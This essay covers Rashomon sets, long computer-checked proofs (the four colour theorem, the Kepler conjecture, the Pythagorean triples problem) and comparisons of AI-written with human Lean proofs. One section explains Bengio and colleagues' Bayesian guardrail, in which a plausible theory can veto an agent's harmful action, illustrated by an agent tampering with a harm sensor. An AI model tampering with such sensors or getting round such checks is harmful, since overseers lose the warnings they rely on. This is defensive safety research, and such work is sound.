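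A fourth option is to show every model that is nearly as good as the best, a collection researchers now call a **Rashomon set**. The statistician Leo Breiman drew attention to such sets in 2001 and named the effect after *Rashomon*, a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. He pointed out that there are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables from 30, and that many of the resulting models may fit almost equally well but imply different conclusions about which variables matter.

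Comparing the models in these sets reveals conflicts that can't be seen in a single model. In 2020 Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun studied models that predict whether people will reoffend. They found that a model only 1% less accurate than the best one could disagree with it about over 17% of people. For 44% of people, the prediction depended on which model within that 1% was used.

A Rashomon set needs a cutoff, however, and the theories it excludes may hold more of the probability in total than those it includes. In the 20-question example, 21,700 theories are at least a tenth as probable as the best one. That is far too many to read, yet together they hold only 13% of the probability.

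### One tree against a forest

Decision trees show how much accuracy a reader might lose by insisting on one small model. A tree sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, with an answer at the end of each branch. A random forest, which Breiman introduced in 2001, grows a hundred or more trees on random resamples of the data and combines their answers by majority vote. The votes count equally, so a forest isn't a true posterior mixture, but it also combines many readable models into one answer.

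Breiman compared the two on ten datasets. These are his error rates on new cases for four of them:

| Task | Single tree | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Predicting diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| Recognising printed letters | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |

Using a single tree instead of a forest lowers accuracy by about one percentage point for diabetes, but makes more than three times as many mistakes for printed letters. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and forests an F. If a typical case passes through ten questions in one tree, checking a 500-tree forest's answer by hand means following about 5,000 questions. Reading one tree from the forest doesn't help much, because its answer is only one of 500 votes.

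Having many good models can also help readers. Lesia Semenova, Cynthia Rudin and Ronald Parr have argued that a large Rashomon set is more likely to contain a simple model. In a case like the diabetes data, people could choose that model and lose little, because the models mostly agree about the cases that come up. But if the models disagree about a rare and dangerous case, people who keep only the most readable one lose the warning that the disagreement would have given them.

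### When one theory can block an action

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a way to keep such warnings from being outvoted. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which, so a majority vote could overrule that person. If even the most worried member considers an action safe enough, however, the true risk must be acceptable, because the member who is right can't have estimated a higher risk.

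In the drug example, a guardrail that allowed risks of up to 20% would approve the drug if it used the 14% average, but block it if it used the 60% estimate from the theory that predicts the highest risk.

Real theories aren't equally plausible, and someone could invent a theory in which any given action is a disaster. Bengio and colleagues therefore rank the theories by posterior probability. A theory gets a veto only if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The third drug theory has a probability of 0.2 out of a total of 1, so it gets a veto if α is 0.2 or less.

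They prove that if α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory keeps its veto for as long as the system runs. The highest estimate of the probability of harm among the theories with a veto is then at least as high as the true probability. The proof requires the true theory to be among the candidates, but the observations need not be independent.

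This can protect against harm even when the data can't show which theory is right. Suppose that under one theory an alarm sounds when harm occurs, and under another it sounds when a sensor records harm. As long as the sensor has never failed, both theories fit the data equally well. If α is small enough, both keep their veto. If tampering with the sensor is harmful under the first theory, its veto can block the first attempt to tamper.

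The guarantee requires a very small α when there are many theories. Suppose the million theories in the 20-question example all had the same prior. For 95% confidence, α would have to be below about 5 × 10⁻⁸, and all but about 1,350 of the theories would then have a veto. With a larger α of 0.1%, only about 880 theories would have a veto, and each of them differs from the favoured answers on at most three questions. If an action were harmful whenever ten or more favoured answers were wrong, none of the 880 would predict harm, although the full mixture would put the risk at 24%. In this case the average is more cautious than the veto, because it adds up the small probabilities of more than 600,000 theories that predict harm.

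Bengio and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a small simulation. An agent repeatedly chose among ten actions with unknown rewards, for up to 25 steps, and a reward above a certain level caused an explosion. There were 1,024 possible theories about the rewards. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when it accepted a 10% risk at each step, since taking that risk 25 times gives about a 93% chance of an explosion.

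The 2026 design uses the average. It withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the estimated probability of harm by more than a set limit. If the limit is strict, even a low-probability theory can block an answer. With a limit of 1%, for instance, a theory that predicts certain harm can block an answer once the theory's own probability passes 1%.

A veto reduces the need to survey the other theories only when the machine blocks an action, because blocking takes just one plausible theory that predicts harm. If that theory is short, a person can read it and judge whether the prediction makes sense. This check matters because, as Bengio and colleagues note, some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. Allowing an action requires knowing that no theory with a veto predicts harm. A person can't check all of those theories by reading, so the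 machine has to search them. If the search misses the one theory that predicts the harm, a person can't tell the mistaken approval from a sound one.

Bengio and colleagues list this search as an open problem. They write that deciding which theories should have a veto is much harder than approximating the posterior. They also expect a complete theory of the evidence to be too large for these calculations in general. They suggest looking for bounds that need only partial explanations, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong before they take a risk.

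## Long computer proofs: the four colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture

In 1852 Francis Guthrie noticed, while colouring a map of the English counties, that four colours were enough to give neighbouring counties different colours. He asked whether four would be enough for any map. They are, but every correct proof so far has used a computer to go through more cases than a person could reliably check. Mathematicians have been trying to shorten and clarify the proof since 1976, so its history gives some idea of how well people can come to understand a derivation that is correct but too long to read.

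Alfred Kempe published a short, readable proof of the four colour theorem in 1879. The proof was wrong, but Percy Heawood didn't find the mistake until eleven years later.

### How the four colour proof works

Later proofs kept Kempe's plan. If the theorem were false, there would be a smallest map that needs five colours, and four would be enough for every map with fewer countries. The proof rules out this smallest map with a list of **configurations**, which are small groups of neighbouring countries. The list must have two properties:

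- It is **unavoidable**, meaning that any smallest counterexample would have to contain at least one configuration on the list.
- Each configuration is **reducible**, meaning that no smallest counterexample can contain it. In the simplest case, one can remove the configuration, colour the rest of the map with four colours, and always extend that colouring to the missing countries, perhaps after swapping some colours outside.

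For a small list, a person can prove unavoidability by hand with discharging, a method Heinrich Heesch developed. Robin Wilson gives an example in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*. It is enough to consider maps where three countries meet at every corner and every country has at least five neighbours. Each country with k neighbours gets a charge of 6 − k. By Euler's formula for maps, the charges always add up to 12.

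Now suppose that no five-sided country touches another five-sided country or a six-sided one. Let each five-sided country give a fifth of its charge to each of its neighbours, which must all have seven or more sides. Since no two five-sided countries touch, at most half of any country's neighbours are five-sided. A country with k sides, where k is at least 7, therefore ends up with a charge of at most

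6 − k + (k/2) × (1/5) = 6 − 0.9k

which is negative. The five-sided and six-sided countries end up with zero, so the total can't be 12. Every such map must therefore contain two adjacent five-sided countries, or a five-sided country next to a six-sided one.

That list has only two entries, but nobody has shown that either is reducible. Mathematicians had to replace them with larger configurations, which required a longer list and more elaborate rules for moving charge.

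Proving reducibility takes more work. In 1913 George Birkhoff showed that a diamond of four five-sided countries is reducible. The ring of six countries around the diamond has 31 essentially different colourings. Sixteen of them extend to the diamond directly. The other 15 extend after a swap of two colours throughout a connected block of countries.

The number of colourings roughly triples with each country added to the ring, reaching 199,291 for a ring of 14. Edward Moore constructed a map in which no reducible configuration has a ring of 11 or fewer countries, so any proof of this kind needs at least one ring of 12, which has 22,144 colourings. Wilson concludes that such a proof is almost certainly unattainable without a computer.

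### Fifty years of revisions

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed the first correct proof of the four colour theorem at the University of Illinois in 1976. They did the final discharging by hand, using 487 rules and examining about 10,000 neighbourhoods. They also used some 1,200 hours of computer time, mainly to test reducibility. They estimated that someone working 40 hours a week would need five years to check the computer's output for one of the harder configurations by hand.

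In *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, Robin Thomas (1998) quotes Appel and Haken, who wrote that a reader of their proof faced 50 pages of text and diagrams, 85 pages with almost 2,500 more diagrams, and 400 pages of microfiche. Few mathematicians read the proof in detail. Ulrich Schmidt checked about 40% of the discharging part in the year he had for his master's thesis and found a mistake that took Haken two weeks to correct.

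Appel and Haken's proof survived its mistakes because its parts were replaceable. Before publication, Appel's daughter Laurel went through 700 pages and found about 800 errors, mostly typos. She corrected all but 50 herself, and repairing the rest took five days. If a configuration turned out not to be reducible, Appel and Haken could usually find others to use instead. Five years earlier, Yoshio Shimamoto had found a much shorter argument in which the whole theorem depended on one configuration. A 26-hour computer run showed that this configuration lacked the required property, so the argument failed. A long theory made of many replaceable parts may likewise be easier to trust than a short one that depends on a single calculation.

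Thomas and his colleagues Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders and Paul Seymour tried to verify the 1976 proof and gave up after a week. They spent a year writing their own, which they published in 1997. It has 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules, and a computer can check all the case work in a few hours. They also wrote out the unavoidability part in about 13,000 lines that a person could check one at a time. Thomas admits that he and his colleagues didn't have the persistence to check every line.

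The lists have grown since then because mathematicians have required them to meet further conditions. *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (2009) uses only the simplest kind of reducible configuration. In *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (2026), Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues wanted a list that would let a program simplify a map in many places at once.

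| Proof | Configurations | Largest ring | Colourings of that ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appel and Haken, as published in 1977 | 1,482 | 14 | 199,291 |
| Robertson and colleagues, 1997 | 633 | 14 | 199,291 |
| *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* | 2,822 | 16 | about 1.8 million |
| Inoue and colleagues, 2026 | 8,202 | 18 | about 16 million |

The part that people have to read became shorter and better organised, especially between 1976 and 1997, but the case work remained far too large for a person to survey.

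The 2026 proof is the largest of the four, but we learn the most about maps from it. Earlier proofs showed that every map contains at least one place where it can be simplified. Inoue and colleagues showed that the number of such places grows in proportion to the size of the map, and that they occur even in "flat" regions where every country has six neighbours. This led to a method that colours a map with n countries in time proportional to n, as Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues (2026) report in *Four-Coloring Planar Graphs in Linear Time*. The time was proportional to n⁴ with Appel and Haken's method and n² with the 1997 one.

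Nobody needs to look at the 8,202 configurations. There were more than 2¹⁰⁰ neighbourhoods to consider, so Inoue and colleagues designed a program that handles them in groups and finishes in a couple of hours on 256 processor cores. They intend people to read and verify the mathematics and the program, so that the computer only has to run it. A reader can therefore understand how the search works without seeing what it found in any particular case.

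Many mathematicians still want more than that. Wilson quotes Ian Stewart's complaint that the 1976 proof made the answer look like "a kind of monstrous coincidence", because it gave no reason why a suitable list should exist. In Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026), Carsten Thomassen, who helped discover the new proof, says he would like a proof without a computer and will never stop thinking about it.

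### What Gonthier's formal proof settled

Running a program repeatedly can reveal a hardware fault but not a programming mistake. In *Formal Proof* (2008), Georges Gonthier gives this as his reason for wanting a formal proof. In 2000 he began with part of the 1997 code and proved that it met its specification. But the specification might also have been wrong, so he then formalised the whole theorem in the proof assistant Coq, finishing in 2005. The proof is about 60,000 lines long.

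Gonthier wrote a program that tests whether a configuration is reducible and proved, once, that whenever it returns "true" the configuration is reducible. Coq then runs the program on each of the 633 configurations, so the calculations don't have to be written out and the proof for each configuration is only a few lines long. For a ring of 14, a run covers about 20 million cases, because the program tracks how the blocks of swappable colours are arranged as well as the colours themselves.

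A sceptic who trusts Coq needs to read little more than about 40 lines that define maps and neighbouring regions, and about 100 that set out the properties of the real numbers. With an earlier version of the theorem, they would have had to understand 5,000 lines of specialised definitions.

Formalising the proof also taught Gonthier some mathematics. He had to replace arguments that relied on pictures, and in doing so he found a definition of a planar map that he believes is new. In one part, the formal argument was simpler than the informal one it was based on. These discoveries clarified the general theory of maps but didn't explain why these 633 configurations work. Gonthier took the list of configurations from the 1997 proof.

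### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the way greengrocers stack oranges, which fills π/√18, or about 74%. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved this in 1998, following a strategy that László Fejes Tóth had suggested in the 1950s. A packing has infinitely many balls, so they showed that any better packing would have to contain a small cluster that breaks a certain rule, and then that no such cluster exists.

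In the version of the rule that Hales later prepared for formal checking, which is the easiest to state, every ball has radius 1 and each neighbour of a given ball gets a score. A neighbour that touches the ball scores 1, and the score falls steadily with distance, reaching zero when the two centres are 2.52 apart. The rule is that the scores never add up to more than 12. In the greengrocer's stack the total is exactly 12, because every ball touches exactly 12 others and the next nearest are too far away to add to the score.

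A cluster that broke the rule would need at least 13 neighbours within that distance, and there isn't room for many more. This makes the problem finite, with three coordinates to choose for each neighbour. A computer deals with it in two stages:

1. It lists every network that the neighbours could form if one drew lines between those that are close together.
2. For each network, it calculates an upper limit on the total count. It replaces the curved geometry with simpler linear constraints, which turn the problem into a standard kind of optimisation called linear programming. Hundreds of separately proved inequalities justify the replacements.

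In every case the limit is too low for the cluster to break the rule.

*A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) describes the original proof as a long mathematical text and "three major pieces of computer code". The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to a panel of twelve referees. After four years, their leader, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The proof did not appear in full until 2006.

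By then Hales had started Flyspeck, a project to produce a formal proof, and he and his collaborators completed it in 2014. According to *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015), a computer can check the main argument in about five hours. That argument reduces the conjecture to three large calculations: the list of networks, the linear programs and the inequalities. Checking the inequalities alone took about 5,000 hours of processor time.

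As with the four colour theorem, the case list did not keep shrinking. Hales's original list had 5,128 networks. In 2006 Tobias Nipkow, Gertrud Bauer and Paula Schultz formally verified that he had missed none and cut the list to 2,771. When Hales rewrote the proof for Flyspeck, he used a looser definition of which networks to include, which raised the number to 18,762. A computer can check more cases with very little extra work, so a mathematician can lengthen the list if that makes the written argument easier to formalise.

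Flyspeck settled whether the proof was correct, which the referees had been unable to do, because it checked the calculations as well as the text. Readers still have to check that the formal statement matches what Kepler meant. The project also used two proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle, so someone has to confirm that the list of networks means the same thing in both. A mathematician can understand why the problem reduces to a ball and its neighbours, but beyond that, the reason the total never exceeds 12 is that the computer tried every network and found none that did.

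### Two hundred terabytes

The whole numbers 3, 4 and 5 form a Pythagorean triple because 3² + 4² = 5². According to *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024), the whole numbers from 1 to n can each be coloured red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple is all one colour if n is at most 7,824, but not if n is larger.

The two halves of this answer need very different amounts of evidence. A single valid colouring is enough to show that 7,824 is possible. It takes up less than a kilobyte, and a laptop can check it almost immediately. Showing that 7,825 is impossible means ruling out all 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings, a number with 2,356 digits. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, did this by splitting the problem into many smaller ones and using a program that eliminates huge numbers of colourings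 at once. The computation took about two days on 800 processor cores and produced a proof of almost 200 terabytes, which would take about 250,000 years to read at an ordinary speed.

They compressed the proof into a 68-gigabyte certificate from which anyone can rebuild it. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes how other researchers then rebuilt the proof and checked it with a program they had formally proved correct. Their more detailed version filled 389 terabytes, and checking its million cases took 2,608 days of processor time.

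The check still assumes that the logical formula given to the computer expresses the original question. This is easy to confirm by eye, because the formula only requires that no triple be all red or all blue. So a person can fully understand the question and the method and be almost certain of the answer. But the proof does not explain why the colouring fails at 7,825 instead of at 5,000 or ten million, and there may be no shorter explanation.

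### A vast proof by people

People also write long proofs, such as the proof of the classification theorem for finite simple groups. These groups are the building blocks of all finite systems of symmetry, much as primes are for whole numbers. Each one belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. About a hundred mathematicians proved this, mostly between the 1950s and the early 1980s, in several hundred articles that total more than 10,000 pages.

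Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but one case still had a serious gap. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed it in 2004 with about 1,200 more pages. Since 1994 a smaller group has been publishing a reorganised proof, which they expect to run to about 5,000 pages. Formal checking has covered at least one early part, the odd order theorem. Gonthier and his colleagues completed a Coq proof of it in 2012. Walter Feit and John Thompson's original proof, published in 1963, took 255 pages.

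Very few people have understood the whole classification of finite simple groups, so group theorists rely on one another for the parts they haven't read. Unlike the 200-terabyte proof of the Boolean Pythagorean triples theorem, it was written by people who each understood their own part, and many of the parts turned out to be useful elsewhere. Their understanding also let mathematicians reorganise the proof and roughly halve its length.

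### Tymoczko's argument and the replies

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the four colour theorem had changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. He thought a proof must be convincing, surveyable, and possible to write out in formal logic. Because nobody can survey the reducibility calculations, he saw the 1976 proof as a traditional proof with a gap filled by a well-designed experiment, which consists of running a program and observing its output. He concluded that anyone who accepts the theorem accepts experimental evidence as part of mathematics. Secco and Pereira (2017) discuss how this contrast between proofs and experiments relates to Ludwig Wittgenstein's philosophy.

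Tymoczko compared the computer to an imaginary Martian genius called Simon. Other Martians can follow Simon's early proofs and find them correct. His later proofs are too long for anyone else to follow, and the Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought that people who appealed to a computer were doing much the same.

Some critics replied that proofs by people have always had an empirical element too. A mathematician who checks page 200 of a proof trusts their memory of page 20, and often relies on theorems they have never checked. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued in 1980 that even a calculation on paper depends on beliefs about the reliability of the person doing it. The mathematician Ted Swart added that people, unlike computers, get tired.

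The record supports this reply on the question of certainty. Kempe's proof was short enough for anyone to survey, yet its mistake went unnoticed for eleven years. The error Schmidt found was in the part of Appel and Haken's proof that they had done by hand. But the reply is weaker for a program that only one group has written and run. Thomas could be confident in the 1997 proof largely because two of his students and another student in Slovenia had confirmed the calculations with their own programs.

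Paul Teller made a different objection in 1980. He argued that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that being surveyable isn't what makes it a proof. Nobody rejects a proof because students can't follow it. If mathematicians find another reliable way to check proofs, they change their methods without changing the meaning of "proof".

This is the more convincing reply, and Gonthier's work has strengthened it. His proof is no more surveyable than the one Tymoczko criticised, but a program can check every step, and hardly anyone now doubts the theorem. Tymoczko was still right that some of the evidence is empirical. Gonthier says that people establish from experience that the proof checker is reliable, because it has run on so many different inputs. Those runs are much stronger evidence than a few runs of a program written for a single theorem.

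A kernel also weakens the comparison with Simon, since the Martians could have asked him to write his proofs in a form that a small, trusted program could check. But a kernel can't test a theory against observation. If Simon had given them a theory of the liver cell that was too long to survey, they would have had much the same reasons to believe it that Tymoczko described.

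## How machine-written proofs differ in structure from human ones

Lean's kernel checks a tangled proof as reliably as a tidy one, so an AI system can write a correct proof without organising it the way a mathematician would. AI systems have now written enough formal proofs for researchers to compare them with human ones. Much of this work concerns lemmas, because reusing a lemma can shorten a proof enormously.

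### How much a lemma can save

Suppose that 0 has some property, and that whenever a number n has it, so does n + 1. We want to prove that 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824, has the property, without using induction. Lemma 1 states that the property passes from any n to n + 2, and its proof applies the original rule twice. Lemma 2 gets from n to n + 4 by applying lemma 1 twice. Each lemma doubles the jump, so lemma 30 gets from 0 to 2³⁰ in one step. The proof has 30 lemmas with two steps each. Without lemmas, we would have to apply the original rule about a billion times.

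In logic, a **cut** is the step of proving an intermediate claim and then using it. Gerhard Gentzen proved in 1935 that cuts are never necessary in pure logic. His method, cut elimination, roughly amounts to replacing each use of the claim with a copy of its proof.

The copies can multiply much faster than in the chain of 30 lemmas. Suppose a lemma turns any argument into the same argument done twice. Applying that lemma to itself gives four copies. Doubling four times gives 16 copies, doubling 16 times gives 65,536, and doubling 65,536 times gives a number of copies with 19,729 digits, though each stage needs only one more lemma.

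Orevkov (1979), in *Lower bounds for lengthening of proofs after cut-elimination*, constructed a series of theorems whose proofs become far longer without lemmas. The length of the k-th proof is at most proportional to k with lemmas, but without them it grows faster than 2ᵏ, 2 to the power 2ᵏ, or any other exponential tower of fixed height. One theorem in the series has a 253-line proof with lemmas. Resolution, a standard method in automatic provers, can't form such lemmas and needs at least 10¹⁹²⁰⁰ clauses to prove the same theorem. Statman (1979), in *Lower bounds on Herbrand's theorem*, found the same kind of growth.

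### Human mathematics as the compressible part

Some of this growth is visible in ordinary mathematics. In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) studied mathlib, Lean's main library, which hundreds of people have written. They calculated how long each of its roughly 460,000 definitions, lemmas and theorems would be if every reference were expanded into Lean's basic symbols.

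The typical entry is 50 to 120 words and symbols long, however many layers of earlier entries it rests on. But each extra layer roughly doubles the entry's length when fully expanded. The deepest entries rest on about 300 layers, and the longest would expand to about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols. One theorem in calculus is nine words and symbols long but would expand to 2 × 10⁵⁴.

Aksenov and colleagues explain this by comparing numbers with strings of letters. If we have names for 1, 10, 100 and so on up to 100,000, we can write any number below a million as a sum of at most 54 named numbers. Six names are enough because the order of the terms in a sum doesn't matter. Order matters in arbitrary strings of letters, and there are so many long strings that a short dictionary of abbreviations barely shortens most of them. Measurements of Mathlib fit the number model much better than the string model.

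They conclude that human mathematics is the small, compressible part of all the mathematics that follows from the axioms. Much of the rest consists of statements like "no assignment of true and false satisfies this logical formula". For a typical long formula, mathematicians believe that the shortest proof is exponentially long, no matter what definitions are introduced. The 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples proves such a statement.

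Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, argue that even AI agents a billion times faster than people will have to keep to compressible paths. A billionfold speedup offsets only about 30 doublings in proof length, as in the chain of 30 lemmas, and mathlib already has ten times that many layers.

This is a good argument that any prover must reuse lemmas to get far, but not that people would recognise those lemmas. Aksenov and colleagues measured only mathlib, and a machine's library could grow in the same way from completely different building blocks.

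### Measuring OpenAI's proofs against mathlib

*Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compared human and AI-written proofs. The largest AI collection was OpenAI's public library of AI-written mathematics, from which Aryal compiled a random sample of 96 of the 524 projects, with about 36,000 theorems. The three smaller AI collections were Math Inc's formalisation of sphere packing, AxiomProver's solutions to the 2025 Putnam competition, and Aristotle's solutions to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The human proofs came from mathlib and two research projects, which formalised Carleson's theorem and sphere eversion.

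People usually write Lean proofs as short commands, called tactics, which Lean turns into a complete derivation for the kernel to check. Aryal measured these derivations, counting each step as one unit of size. To find how well a proof reuses its own parts, Aryal calculated three sizes:

1. S is the size of the proof after removing every intermediate claim.
2. A is the size after putting back those of the author's claims that save space.
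3. G is the size if one instead names every repeated piece that is worth naming, whether or not the author named it.

Naming a piece of a proof saves space exactly when (u − 1)p is greater than u + 1, where p is the number of steps in the piece and u is the number of times the proof uses it. Naming a piece that is used only once therefore never saves space.

The author's claims save log₂(S/A) bits out of about log₂(S/G) available, where S is the number of steps in the proof without claims, A is the number with the author's claims, and G is the number with every useful piece named. The **realised compression** of a collection is the total bits saved across its proofs divided by the total available. For example, if a proof has S = 1,000, A = 500 and G = 250, the author's claims save one bit out of two, or 50%.

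| Collection | Proofs with an intermediate claim | Proofs larger with their claims than without | Realised compression | Realised compression in proofs without automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mathlib | 17% | 13% | 73% | 86% |
| Two human research projects | 33% | 26% | 61% | 82% |
| OpenAI | 47% | 40% | 31% | 55% |
| Sphere packing (AI) | 54% | 50% | 14% | 33% |
| Putnam (AI) | 73% | 67% | 30% | not given |
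| IMO (AI) | 69% | 55% | 33% | not given |

The last column leaves out proofs that call automated tactics, such as Lean's procedure for integer arithmetic. When such a tactic succeeds, it writes a certificate into the derivation, often with many repeated steps that no author could have named. In mathlib, for instance, the proof that a certain 8-by-8 matrix has determinant 1 takes 561,653 steps without claims. Naming the repeated pieces would reduce it to 21,052, but the author's layout saves no steps. Automation explains part of the gap between OpenAI and mathlib, but a large gap remains when these proofs are left out.

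The 40% figure is weaker evidence against OpenAI's proofs than it seems. Of OpenAI's proofs, 47% state any intermediate claim, so about 85% of those are larger with their claims than without. The same calculation gives about 76% for mathlib. The main difference is that OpenAI's proofs state claims more often. A claim used once adds a little length, but it can also help a reader see where the argument is going. Mathematicians often write such claims, and in mathlib 74% of intermediate claims are used exactly once.

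The possible savings are also small. Aryal's averages imply that naming every useful piece and dropping every claim that saves nothing would shorten OpenAI's proofs by about 10% and mathlib's by about 2%. None of the collections comes close to the explosive growth in Orevkov's theorems. Aksenov and colleagues' figure of 10¹⁰⁴ symbols for mathlib is compatible with this because they also expanded every lemma and definition in the library, while Aryal removed only the claims inside each proof. Most of the saving in human mathematics apparently comes from sharing results between proofs.

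Aryal's method also misses lemmas that would cover several similar cases, because it counts two pieces as repeated only if they are identical. If someone wrote out the billion-step proof in full, the jumps from 0 to 2 and from 2 to 4 would count as different pieces, though lemma 1 covers both. We can therefore learn little from the figures about how well AI systems generalise, which is arguably the more important part of writing a good lemma.

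### What did not hold up

OpenAI's proofs have a median of 27 steps, against 18.5 for mathlib's. Aryal attributes most of the extra length to automated tactics, which OpenAI's proofs use five times as often. A randomly chosen OpenAI project has longer proofs than a randomly chosen mathlib project 87% of the time, or 73% of the time when counting only proofs without automation. Proofs in the human research projects are slightly longer than OpenAI's, with a median of 29 steps.

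OpenAI's proofs also seemed to have more to gain from their authors' own claims, but this difference disappeared in proofs without automation. In an early comparison of 67 projects, lemmas shared within a project seemed to save more in OpenAI's proofs than in mathlib's, but with 94 projects the difference was no longer statistically significant.

Aryal also compared the kinds of steps in each proof. He reduced each step to its logical form, removing names and most of the content, and compared how often each form occurs. OpenAI's mix of steps was 5.8 times as far from mathlib's as random samples of mathlib were from the rest of it. Counting each automated certificate as a single step reduced this ratio to 3.7. For the human research projects, the same change reduced the ratio from 1.8 to 1.1, about what chance would produce.

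This comparison does not control for subject matter. One of the main remaining differences is that OpenAI's proofs contain more chains of inequalities, perhaps only because its projects cover topics where inequalities are common. The compression figures are less affected because they compare each proof with its own claim-free form, but some subjects may still involve more repetition than others.

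Results from the smaller collections should be read with more caution. Two-thirds of the IMO theorems no longer compiled in Aryal's version of Lean, which left 29 proofs to measure. Longer proofs were more likely to fail, so the 29 are probably shorter than average.

### Proving Euclid again

*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* controls for subject matter by having AI systems prove theorems that already have a human proof. It uses all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*. Claude Opus 4.6 proved the whole set three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra proved it once each. For each proposition, a fresh copy of the model received only the statement and a list of the definitions, axioms and earlier propositions it could cite.

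The researchers then compared the proofs' citations, measuring the similarity of two proofs as the number of results both cite divided by the number that at least one cites. If one proof cites four results, another cites five, and they share three, the similarity is 3/6, or 0.5. The average similarity was 0.68 between two Opus proofs of the same proposition and 0.37 between an Opus proof and Euclid's. The other two models' proofs were also more similar to Opus's than to Euclid's.

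About 40% of Opus's citations were to definitions, postulates and other basic principles, compared with 13% of Euclid's. The researchers call this "building from the ground up". For Proposition 5.18, which concerns ratios, Euclid cites three earlier theorems, while Opus's proof goes back to the definition of equal ratios and shares none of his citations. Where Opus's proofs differed from Euclid's, nearly half of its extra citations were to results that Euclid's proof also depends on, directly or through other theorems.

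Machine proofs diverged from human ones more often when the propositions were more complex. Opus took a different route in 27% of its proofs overall, rising from 10% for propositions with the shortest human proofs to 69% for those with the longest. GPT-6 Astra followed the same pattern. Fable 5.1 took a different route only 34 times, too few to show a clear trend.

The two similarity figures probably exaggerate how differently the models reason. In 68% of cases, Opus followed the same route as Euclid but with more or less detail, for example by citing a postulate that Euclid used but did not mention. The 0.68 similarity figure also compares a model with itself. A fairer standard would be the similarity between two people's independent proofs of the propositions, which the study did not measure.

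The experiment also gave the models little reason to rely on established theorems. A mathematician writing a long book proves a theorem partly to save effort later, but each copy of the model proved one proposition and never needed it again. The researchers told GPT-6 Astra to prefer earlier theorems, but this made almost no difference. Showing it a table of those theorems' statements helped slightly.

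### Tools that shorten AI proofs

If AI proofs are longer than they need to be, software may be able to shorten them afterwards. The simplest tools delete the parts a proof doesn't use. *AXLE* (2026) describes a program that repeatedly removes unused tactics and claims, since one deletion can make another possible. It undoes any round of changes that breaks the proof.

Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *ProofOptimizer*, trained a language model to shorten whole proofs. The model proposed rewrites, Lean checked them, and the shorter ones that passed became training data, so no person had to supply examples. They then ran the model repeatedly on its own best result. The average proof length fell from 334 tokens (words and symbols) to 75 on competition problems, and from 1,468 to 811 on harder, university-level problems. Longer proofs were generally harder to shorten, though one shrank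 from 1,097 tokens to 76.

Other AI proofs contain much less obvious waste. *LeanPolish* (Bourigault, 2026) describes a program that tries a fixed list of simplifications at each step and keeps those that Lean accepts. The program removed 19.7% of the text from one set of proofs by the AI system Goedel-Prover, 1.3% from AxiomProver's Putnam proofs, at most 0.5% from Aristotle's IMO proofs, and 0.27% from mathlib. By this measure, Aristotle's proofs are nearly as tidy as mathlib's. About half of the program's edits were deletions, and fewer than 1% merged similar claims into a more general one.

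A shorter proof isn't necessarily easier to read. *Proof-Refactor* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to reorganise proofs around reusable lemmas. The agents picked out promising fragments, designed and proved more general lemmas to replace them, and rewrote the original proofs to use those lemmas. On 12 Putnam proofs, this removed 4.5% of the words, while an ordinary coding agent told to refactor removed 8.3%. But an AI judge scored the reorganised proofs higher for readability, at 4.26 against 3.99. People who reviewed 28 problems agreed with the judge about which version was better 75% of the time, so the result is suggestive but not strong.

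### Training or kind

Most of the waste in AI proofs seems to come from training. Gu and colleagues and Fu and colleagues both point out that training rewards AI provers for correct proofs but not for clear or short ones. When Gu and colleagues rewarded brevity, a fairly small model learned to make proofs much shorter. The difference between Goedel-Prover and Aristotle in Bourigault's results also suggests that the waste isn't inherent in machine proofs. People trying to finish a particular result also leave assumptions unused, and in Aryal's data the human research projects leave at least as many as OpenAI's do.

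The preference for building from the ground up is harder to explain. Models from two companies share it, and instructions barely changed it. It may still come from training, and the Euclid researchers did not try retraining the models. But it may also have a cause that retraining would not remove. People state general theorems partly because they can't keep a long argument in mind, and a machine with a much larger working memory has less need for them. It would still need lemmas to keep proofs from growing exponentially, but perhaps fewer of them, and in different places than a person would put them.

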